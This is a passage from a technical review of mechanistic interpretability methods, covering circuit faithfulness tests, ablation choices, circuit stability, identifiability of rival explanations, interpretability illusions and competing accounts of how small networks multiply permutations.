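Two more lenient tests address that weaker claim. In the *sufficiency* test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit. This time, rejecting the null supports the proposed circuit. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to pass. A small sample now makes passing harder. Even 20 wins out of 20 would not be enough, since a circuit with a 90% chance of winning each comparison would achieve that about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

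Larger random circuits make the test harder. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 30%.

The *partial necessity* test compares the harm done by removing the proposed circuit with the harm done by removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole network.

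In this test, removing the entire network did less harm on IOI and greater-than than removing the circuit alone. "Removing" meant replacing activations with those from a related input. Replacing all of them gives the model's normal output on that input, whereas replacing only some creates a mixture that may do more harm. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the harm from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

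### One circuit, many scores

Other choices matter just as much. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the way they measured its faithfulness.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though significantly so only for whole heads |
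| Ablate at every token position instead of only those that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that begin "John and Mary" rather than "Mary and John", where John is the giver | Higher |

The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average or divide first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a recovery of $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$, while dividing first gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 137.5\%$. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower figure for their circuit.

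Miller and colleagues also compared the methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. A researcher who saw a score of 130% instead of 87% might also have looked for a different circuit.

Their explanation is that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves what those sentences share, including the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit also has to include whatever determines that a name is needed. They demonstrate this with the compiled network that calculates the proportion of x's. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing it damages the network's output, but replacing its activation with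 one from another input changes nothing, so it belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. When they used the same ablation method to search for the circuit as to define the correct one, three discovery algorithms recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score can refute a claim only if the claim specifies the ablation. This does not justify trying several ablations and reporting the one that gives the best score.

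### Extreme scores on single inputs

The IOI circuit's score sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent on single sentences. Average faithfulness can also be far from 1, which is a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

Miller and colleagues took the wide spread as a sign that the IOI circuit matches the model only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a more benign explanation for the extreme scores. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become very large when the model's own effect is close to zero. Suppose that changing a noun from plural to singular shifts the model's preference between verb forms by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The difference is only 0.20, but the faithfulness score is 21. In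 their experiments, the worst ratios tended to occur where the model's effect was small, while the difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where the effect was large. Researchers should therefore report the difference alongside the ratio. This explanation accounts for the outliers, but not for the finding that the choice of ablation changes the score.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

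The tests so far treat the circuit as fixed. But researchers often find circuits with an algorithm that scores every connection on a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so a different set of prompts might produce a different circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by picking prompts at random, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again on each. To compare two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index:

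$$J = \frac{\text{number of connections in both } E_1 \text{ and } E_2}{\text{number of connections in } E_1 \text{ or } E_2}$$

The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 72 in common.

Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly for each input in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The search algorithms usually estimate these effects from gradients to save time, and with one such method the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

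The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In one version of Llama-3.2, two settings produced circuits for the greater-than task with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so researchers could not choose between them by faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

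Better algorithms may make circuits more consistent across samples. Wu and colleagues introduce one whose circuits overlapped across new samples at least as much as a leading method's, and often more. But the circuits still depended on wording. In GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.799 after rewording prompts, but they derived each circuit from scores pooled over a whole dataset, which may have blended several circuits.

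Wu and colleagues argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from tests of a few templates in small models. The results do show that a claim about "the circuit for subject–verb agreement" needs testing on templates that were not used to find the circuit.

### Looking for the worst case

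A circuit can also perform well on average but fail on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such inputs. For each of three tasks, they took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 others to supply the replacement activations, and tested all one million pairs. They measured how far the circuit's predictions differed from the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and increases as they diverge.

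| Circuit | Mean divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst sentence for the IOI circuit was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". By contrast, the greater-than circuit had the same top answer as the model in all ten of its worst cases.

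The researchers noticed that many of the bad cases for the IOI circuit involved a kiss or a necklace, and speculated that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball, and the dataset had only eight objects. Testing the idea would require new romantic and unromantic objects.

The replacement activations came from sentences with different places and objects, whereas earlier tests had kept these the same. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, this is fair because the three-step explanation gives places and objects no role, so changing them should do no harm. When they kept places and objects the same, the IOI circuit did better on average, but its worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

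The worst results came from a random sample, which can easily miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on one input in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random inputs include no failure is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs. An algorithm that searched for disagreement might find failures sooner, but it could not measure how common they are.

### Networks with a known circuit

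Researchers also need to check how reliable all these tests are. Shi and colleagues' two compiled circuits passed the strict tests, which suggests that those tests do not reject correct circuits. To learn how often the tests accept wrong circuits, researchers could add or delete connections in a known circuit and count how many of the altered versions pass.

But compiled networks are a poor imitation of trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made *InterpBench*, a more realistic benchmark of 86 small transformers. They began with a known circuit, usually from a compiled program, and assigned each of its steps to a part of a new network. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network if swapping an assigned part did not have the same effect as swapping the matching step in the known circuit,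 or if swapping any other part changed the output. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on separate test data.

They then ran five discovery methods on these 16 models. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and drops connections whose ablation makes little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison on circuits from the literature had been much less conclusive. A fast gradient-based method did poorly, but a refined version performed similarly to ACDC.

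A method that succeeds on this benchmark may still fail on a large language model. Most of the benchmark's networks do a single task, and the one for IOI implements a simplified version of the circuit in just six layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. It extends the benchmark so that researchers can train a discovery method on some networks and tasks and test it on others. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in one library, making it easier to compare methods under the same conditions.

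Famous circuits are becoming less useful as benchmarks for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that reports the right attention heads may have remembered them rather than found them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the IOI circuit by referring to published work, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic. A newly trained network with a known circuit would be a fairer test, as long as the circuit was not published before the agent was trained.

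## Can incompatible explanations pass the same test?

Two proposed circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2 shared hardly any connections but reproduced the network's behavior about equally well. Both were imperfect, so a better search might have found a circuit that reproduced it better. But rival explanations can also tie with perfect scores. *Identifiability*, a term from statistics, refers to whether the available evidence singles out one of the explanations considered.

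### Two circuits, one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a very small example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output therefore always equals $X$. Suppose a researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The output is still $X$ if only $A$ or only $B$ remains. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are all perfectly faithful, and testing more inputs will never distinguish between them.

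Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie under a preference for the smallest circuit and under any other preference that treats the two parts alike.

Intervening on a single part does distinguish the circuits, because a circuit that leaves out a part implies that changing that part has no effect. Each row below gives the output when $X = 0$.

| | No intervention | Set $A$ to 1 | Set $B$ to 1 |
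|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit $\{A\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the network throughout. Since $A$ would be 1 if $X$ were 1, setting it to 1 is an interchange intervention.

More generally, let $E$ be the set of explanations under consideration and $Q$ the set of questions that researchers put to the network, including interventions. The explanations that survive are

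$$Z(Q) = \{\, e \in E : e \text{ gives the network's answer to every question in } Q \,\}$$

The evidence identifies an explanation if $Z(Q)$ has exactly one member. Adding questions can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Before the interventions, the right report on the small network would have been that either part is enough to produce the output.

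### Too many explanations or too many causes

Explanations can tie on a test for two reasons. In *underspecification*, many explanations fit the data, and the data are too weak to distinguish between them. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone.

A linear probe can easily be underspecified. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on 768 activations to 500 labelled sentences. If the sentences' activation vectors are linearly independent, infinitely many sets of weights fit all 500 labels exactly, forming a space of $768 - 500 = 268$ dimensions. Two such probes can disagree completely about a new sentence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes restricting which explanations are admissible, for example by allowing only simple probes or preferring small weights. This can produce a single answer, but the restriction is an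 assumption that the 500 sentences do not support.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small and the network with $A$ and $B$ are both cases of overdetermination. The paper's remedy for such cases is to run more tests on the network, usually with more targeted interventions.

The wrong remedy can do harm. A researcher who insisted on the smallest circuit in the example would reject $\{A, B\}$, the only circuit that survives the interventions. But the right remedy may be hard to apply in a large network. We knew which parts to change in the example, whereas a redundant pathway in a large network may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose it.

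### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common ties are, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and where they are.

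They searched in both of the directions that researchers commonly take:

- **Circuit first.** They listed every possible sub-network, deleted the rest of the network, and kept the sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of labelling its neurons with logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down a formula for XOR and tried assigning its intermediate steps to different groups of neurons. They kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

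The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The search in the other direction covered only two formulas, and both matched the network, in 159 ways altogether.

Some of these rivals differ very little. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit, two of which differ only in the last neuron. If $P$ and $R$ are the values that this neuron receives, it computes "not $P$" under one labelling and "$R$ and not $P$" under the other. These differ only when $P$ and $R$ are both 0, and no input produces that combination under either labelling. Two of the formulas that matched the same network are arguably one explanation in different notation, since they assign the same neurons to the same distinctions with 0 and 1 swapped. The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different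 explanations there are. Other explanations do differ substantially, for example in which of two neurons computes "at least one input is 1".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four made no further significant difference.

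XOR is an unusually easy test to pass by luck. There are only $2^4 = 16$ functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, so a sub-network that computed one of them at random would pass one time in 16. A circuit in a language model would be much less likely to pass a test of thousands of varied prompts by luck, but a language model also contains far more candidate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its small final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the full network when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. Ties are therefore not confined to XOR, but this result is little evidence about transformers.

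### A mapping that can match anything

An interchange intervention depends on a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, and a flexible mapping can make the wrong algorithm pass. Take a network that adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that its middle layer holds

$$h = (a,\; b + c,\; c)$$

The later layers add the first two entries and ignore the third, so the network adds $b$ and $c$ before it adds $a$. A researcher nevertheless claims that it computes $a + b$ first. None of the entries is $a + b$, but together they determine it, since $a + (b + c) - c = a + b$. The researcher can therefore rewrite the activations in the coordinates

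$$u = (a + b,\; a,\; c)$$

and swap the first coordinate. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 9) as the source, the test goes as follows:

1. In the new coordinates, the base is (3, 1, 3) and the source is (9, 4, 9).
2. Swapping the first coordinate turns the base into (9, 1, 3).
3. Translated back, the first entry of $h$ is 1, the third is 3, and the second is $9 - 1 + 3 = 11$.
4. The later layers output $1 + 11 = 12$, which is what the researcher's algorithm predicts, since $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$.

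This works for every pair of inputs, so the wrong algorithm scores 100%. The right one also scores 100% if the researcher swaps the second entry of $h$. Which algorithms pass depends on which mappings are allowed. The wrong algorithm fails if $a + b$ has to be a single entry, or if the mapping has to be a rotation, as in the usual form of distributed alignment search. With a rotation, swapping along the direction of $a + b$ gives 10 instead of 12, and no other rotation gives the right answer for every pair.

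Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens in the extreme case. If the mapping can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
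- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because activations that identify the input also determine every variable in the algorithm, whether or not the network uses that variable. The mapping can put a variable's value in one group of coordinates and the remaining information in another. A swap may then create a combination that no input produces. The mapping can translate this combination into any unused activation, including one from which the later layers happen to produce the predicted answer.

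Two of the assumptions are not guaranteed. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct, but they acknowledge that some outputs may be unreachable in some networks. The theorem also shows only that a suitable mapping exists. It might be impossible to learn that mapping from limited data, and the mapping might fail on new inputs.

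They therefore tested whether such mappings can be learned, including for networks that cannot do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, whose one intermediate variable records which of the two names is repeated. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But when the mapping was a small invertible neural network, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The mapping could also match the fully trained smaller models to the algorithm, though less accurately.

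The random models had learned nothing about the task, so the ability to do it must have come from the mapping. In the largest model, a linear mapping's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, whereas the most flexible mapping was close to perfect from the beginning.

In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs had the same relation between their items, equal or unequal. With linear mappings, the proposed variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could be taken as evidence about where the network stores them. With a flexible mapping, this difference between layers disappeared. One exception to the general pattern was an algorithm that merely copies the first item before computing the answer. It stayed at about 50% with every mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mapping's limited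 capacity. The claim that any algorithm can be made to fit holds in theory, but it did not hold for the mappings they could train.

The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training sentences, and this is the most useful result for designing experiments. New names are a more severe test than new sentences about the same people. Another check, also used for probes, is to run the same search on a random network.

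The limits on the mapping are therefore part of the hypothesis. The claim that the network computes $a + b$ rules out little until it includes such limits. An experiment could refute the more specific claim that a rotation of a particular layer isolates $a + b$, even for numbers that were not used to find the rotation. Switching to a more flexible mapping after a failure means proposing a new hypothesis, just as switching to a more complex probe does.

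It is harder to say how strict the limits should be. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and researchers never settled the same question about probes. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Even linear mappings are not completely safe, since theirs sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself did.

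### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching along a single direction can change a network's answer exactly as predicted even if the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Two dimensions are enough to illustrate it.

Suppose part of a network has two activations, $(x, y)$. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" they are $(1, 0)$, and on "The Colosseum is in" they are $(-1, 0)$. $x$ has no effect on the later layers, so it is *disconnected*. The later layers add $y$ to the score for "Paris", but $y$ is 0 on both prompts, so it is *dormant*. This part of the network therefore adds nothing to the score on either prompt, and the difference between the two answers comes from elsewhere.

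Now patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch changes how far the activation extends along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_C + (v \cdot h_E - v \cdot h_C)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Here $h_E$ and $h_C$ are the activations on the two prompts. The patch raises the score for "Paris" by 1, which looks like evidence that $v$ encodes the landmark's location.

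| What the researcher patches | New activation | Added to the score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $x$ alone | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $y$ alone | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| Both, which replaces the whole activation | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The diagonal direction $v$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |

The value along the diagonal differs between the prompts because of $x$, and changing it affects the output because of $y$. An automatic search that rewards the predicted change in the answer may well find the diagonal.

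This can happen in many places in a transformer. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns their activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activations are therefore disconnected from the rest of the model. For indirect object identification, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They do not reject patching along directions altogether, because they also found a direction for the same information that held up under further tests of its role.

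They suggest that dormant pathways can also explain why researchers can sometimes change a model's answer about a fact by editing weights that do not seem to store it. On this account, the edit creates a new route to the answer, so its success is not evidence that those weights stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that these explanations remain useful because they still let people predict and control the output.

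The two-dimensional example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0, -1)$ and lowers the score for "Paris" by 1. Every row of the table fits both the explanation that this part of the network contains two real signals about location that cancel out and the explanation that it contains none that matter. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling signals are possible but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would contain them.

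On either description, replacing the whole activation has no effect. This refutes the claim that the part is responsible for the different answers to these prompts, but not the undisputed claim that patching along $v$ changes the answer. Researchers who find a promising direction can therefore check whether replacing the whole activation also works, and whether the effect remains after they remove the disconnected portion of the direction. The disagreement may have narrowed since. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became an author of the conference version of the original paper.

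### Do papers state what they assume?

The illusion breaks an assumption that Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity, that patching does not activate a dormant route to the answer. They argue that papers making causal claims should list such assumptions and the findings that would count against each. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section doing this. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them. None tested whether a core assumption was false, although three examined how sensitive their results were.

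Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and used two coders. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. To measure their agreement, Lin and Liu used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

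| What the coders judged | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests something that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a measure of success stands in for the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Agreement between the coders was moderate at best, and poor on the question closest to the audit's main point. Between them, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a measure of success in place of the assumptions, depending on how the disagreements are resolved. Lin and Liu attribute the poor agreement to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. They also report that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. Coders cannot tell this from an abstract, so the only evidence for it comes from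 the ten papers deliberately chosen for the original audit.

Some of the audit's descriptions are also inaccurate. In one place it says that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, an assumption they argue against, though it describes their argument correctly elsewhere. It also says that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads to study indirect object identification, but their circuit has 26. Its reference list gets two authors' first names wrong. These mistakes are a reason to check individual entries before relying on the counts.

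The argument for stating assumptions holds regardless of the counts. In the network with $A$ and $B$, the circuit $\{A\}$ is perfectly faithful, but concluding that $A$ alone produces the output still requires assuming that no other part could produce it.

### Separate the rivals or accept them?

One response to a tie is to look for an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. Anyone who thinks a network carries out one particular algorithm and wants to know which one has to do this. For the two labellings of the last XOR neuron, a researcher could force both of its inputs to 0. "Not $P$" predicts an output of 1, and "$R$ and not $P$" predicts 0.

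Sometimes no such intervention exists. In the adding network, if the test allows any linear mapping, the claims about $a + b$ and $b + c$ both predict the right output for every swap in the middle layer. To choose between them, a researcher would have to examine how earlier layers produce these numbers, or justify a stricter limit on the mapping. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

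The other response, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts, is to accept several explanations and judge each by the questions it answers. The paper holds that a network has no single correct explanation, but that there is an objective answer to which explanation does best once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, so the paper says they must report their choice, and readers can then treat it as an assumption.

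This second response is reasonable, but it often leads back to the first. Someone who only wants to predict the small network's output on ordinary inputs can use either $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$. Neither explanation helps a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, because deleting either part alone leaves the output unchanged. Safety work often involves changing a network or predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where explanations that tie on ordinary inputs can make different predictions. A disagreement about a combination of activations that never occurs may not be worth an experiment, unless someone plans to intervene on those activations or has reason to think that new inputs could produce the combination.

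## What happened when two teams explained the same small network differently?

In 2023, three researchers published an explanation of how a small network multiplies permutations. A second team then trained the same network on the same task and published a different explanation. Each team believed it had found the whole algorithm. The network should have been one of the easiest to explain correctly, because it has a single hidden layer and mathematicians understand its task thoroughly.

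### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a row of items. Three items have six permutations. Suppose $s$ swaps the items in the first two places and $t$ swaps those in the last two. Doing $s$ and then $t$ turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, while doing $t$ and then $s$ gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters. Multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other, and $ab$ means doing $b$ first. The product is always a permutation, one permutation changes nothing, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a *group*. The 120 permutations of five items form the group $S_5$.

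The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, as mere labels, and gives a score to each of the 120 possible products. It should score $c = ab$ highest. If we leave out a constant, its whole calculation is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(c)\,\text{ReLU}[\,l_i(a) + r_i(b)\,]$$

where $i$ runs over the 128 neurons and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has a left input $l_i(a)$ for every $a$, a right input $r_i(b)$ for every $b$ and an output weight $u_i(c)$ for every $c$. An explanation has to find the pattern in these 360 numbers per neuron and show how they combine to give the right answer.

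### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. If three items are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. For five items, the *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The *sign* representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Both are among the seven *irreducible* representations of $S_5$, which do not break down into smaller representations.

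The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$.

In the standard representation, this trace is one less than the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. It is 4 when $c$ is the right answer, since $ab$ and $c$ then match on all five items, and 1 when they match on only two.

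The evidence looked strong. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the scores correlated at 0.767 with the traces from the standard representation and at 0.509 with those from the sign representation. Together, the two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign representation and two never fired. Removing the directions that carried the standard $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing those for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference.

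They also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' activations almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had first projected the activations onto the patterns that the entries of $\rho(ab)$ can form, so the result had to be a mixture of those entries. In the neurons that used the standard representation, these patterns accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in activations.

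Chughtai and colleagues found similar results in seven groups and two kinds of network. They concluded that all these networks use the algorithm, although each learns its own selection of representations.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and looked at each neuron's inputs before the ReLU. These took only a few distinct values, and permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset.

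A *subgroup* is a group within a group. With three items, the permutations that leave the third item in place form a subgroup with two members. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a *coset*. The cosets of this subgroup divide the six permutations into three pairs, according to where they send the third item. Multiplying on the other side pairs them by which item ends up in third place.

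In a three-item version of the proposed mechanism, suppose a neuron tests whether $ab$ moves the third item to first place. Permutation $b$ moves that item to some place $k$, and $a$ moves whatever is in some place $j$ to first place, so the item ends up first exactly when $j = k$. The neuron's left input depends only on $j$ and its right input only on $k$, and the two sum to zero when $j = k$. The table gives their sum.

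| | Right input −2 ($k = 1$) | Right input 0 ($k = 2$) | Right input 2 ($k = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input 2 ($j = 1$) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left input 0 ($j = 2$) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left input −2 ($j = 3$) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If the neuron fires, $ab$ does not move the third item to first place, and the output weights raise the scores of permutations that also don't move it there. ReLU turns negative sums into zero too, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With five items and five places, there are 25 such tests, and their results together determine the permutation.

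To find out how common these neurons were, Stander and colleagues defined the *coset concentration* of a neuron's left or right input $f$ for a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \text{Var}[f \text{ within the coset } gH]}{\text{Var}[f]}$$

It is zero if $f$ is constant within every coset. If $f$ is unrelated to the cosets, it is roughly the number of cosets, because the formula sums the variances instead of averaging them. For each neuron, the researchers searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one that gave the lowest value. In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on permutations of six items, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1. The median $S_5$ network still had 100% accuracy after the researchers removed every neuron that scored above 0.0000001, which left 86 of its 128 neurons.

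### Which observations separated the accounts?

The scores could not distinguish the two accounts well. Under the coset account, the network in effect counts how many cosets contain both $ab$ and $c$. For the cosets in the example, this count is the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, which is one more than the trace from the standard representation. Both accounts therefore predict the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues found. Each also predicts that removing the neurons or directions that are important under that account will ruin the network's performance.

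Stander and colleagues pointed to several observations that the matrix account did not predict, mainly coset concentration. Another was that neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons that used merely related subgroups, even though such neurons often share a representation. The team also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation.

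These observations favour the coset account, but none contradicts the matrix account outright. The matrix account does not specify how neurons carry out the multiplication, so it allows neurons whose inputs are constant on cosets.

Stander and colleagues then tested their own account with interventions. If the account was right, for example, reversing the sign of both inputs would not hurt the network's performance, because two inputs that cancel would still cancel, but reversing only one would ruin it. The results matched all the predictions.

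Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. Each column gives average accuracy over 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
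|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

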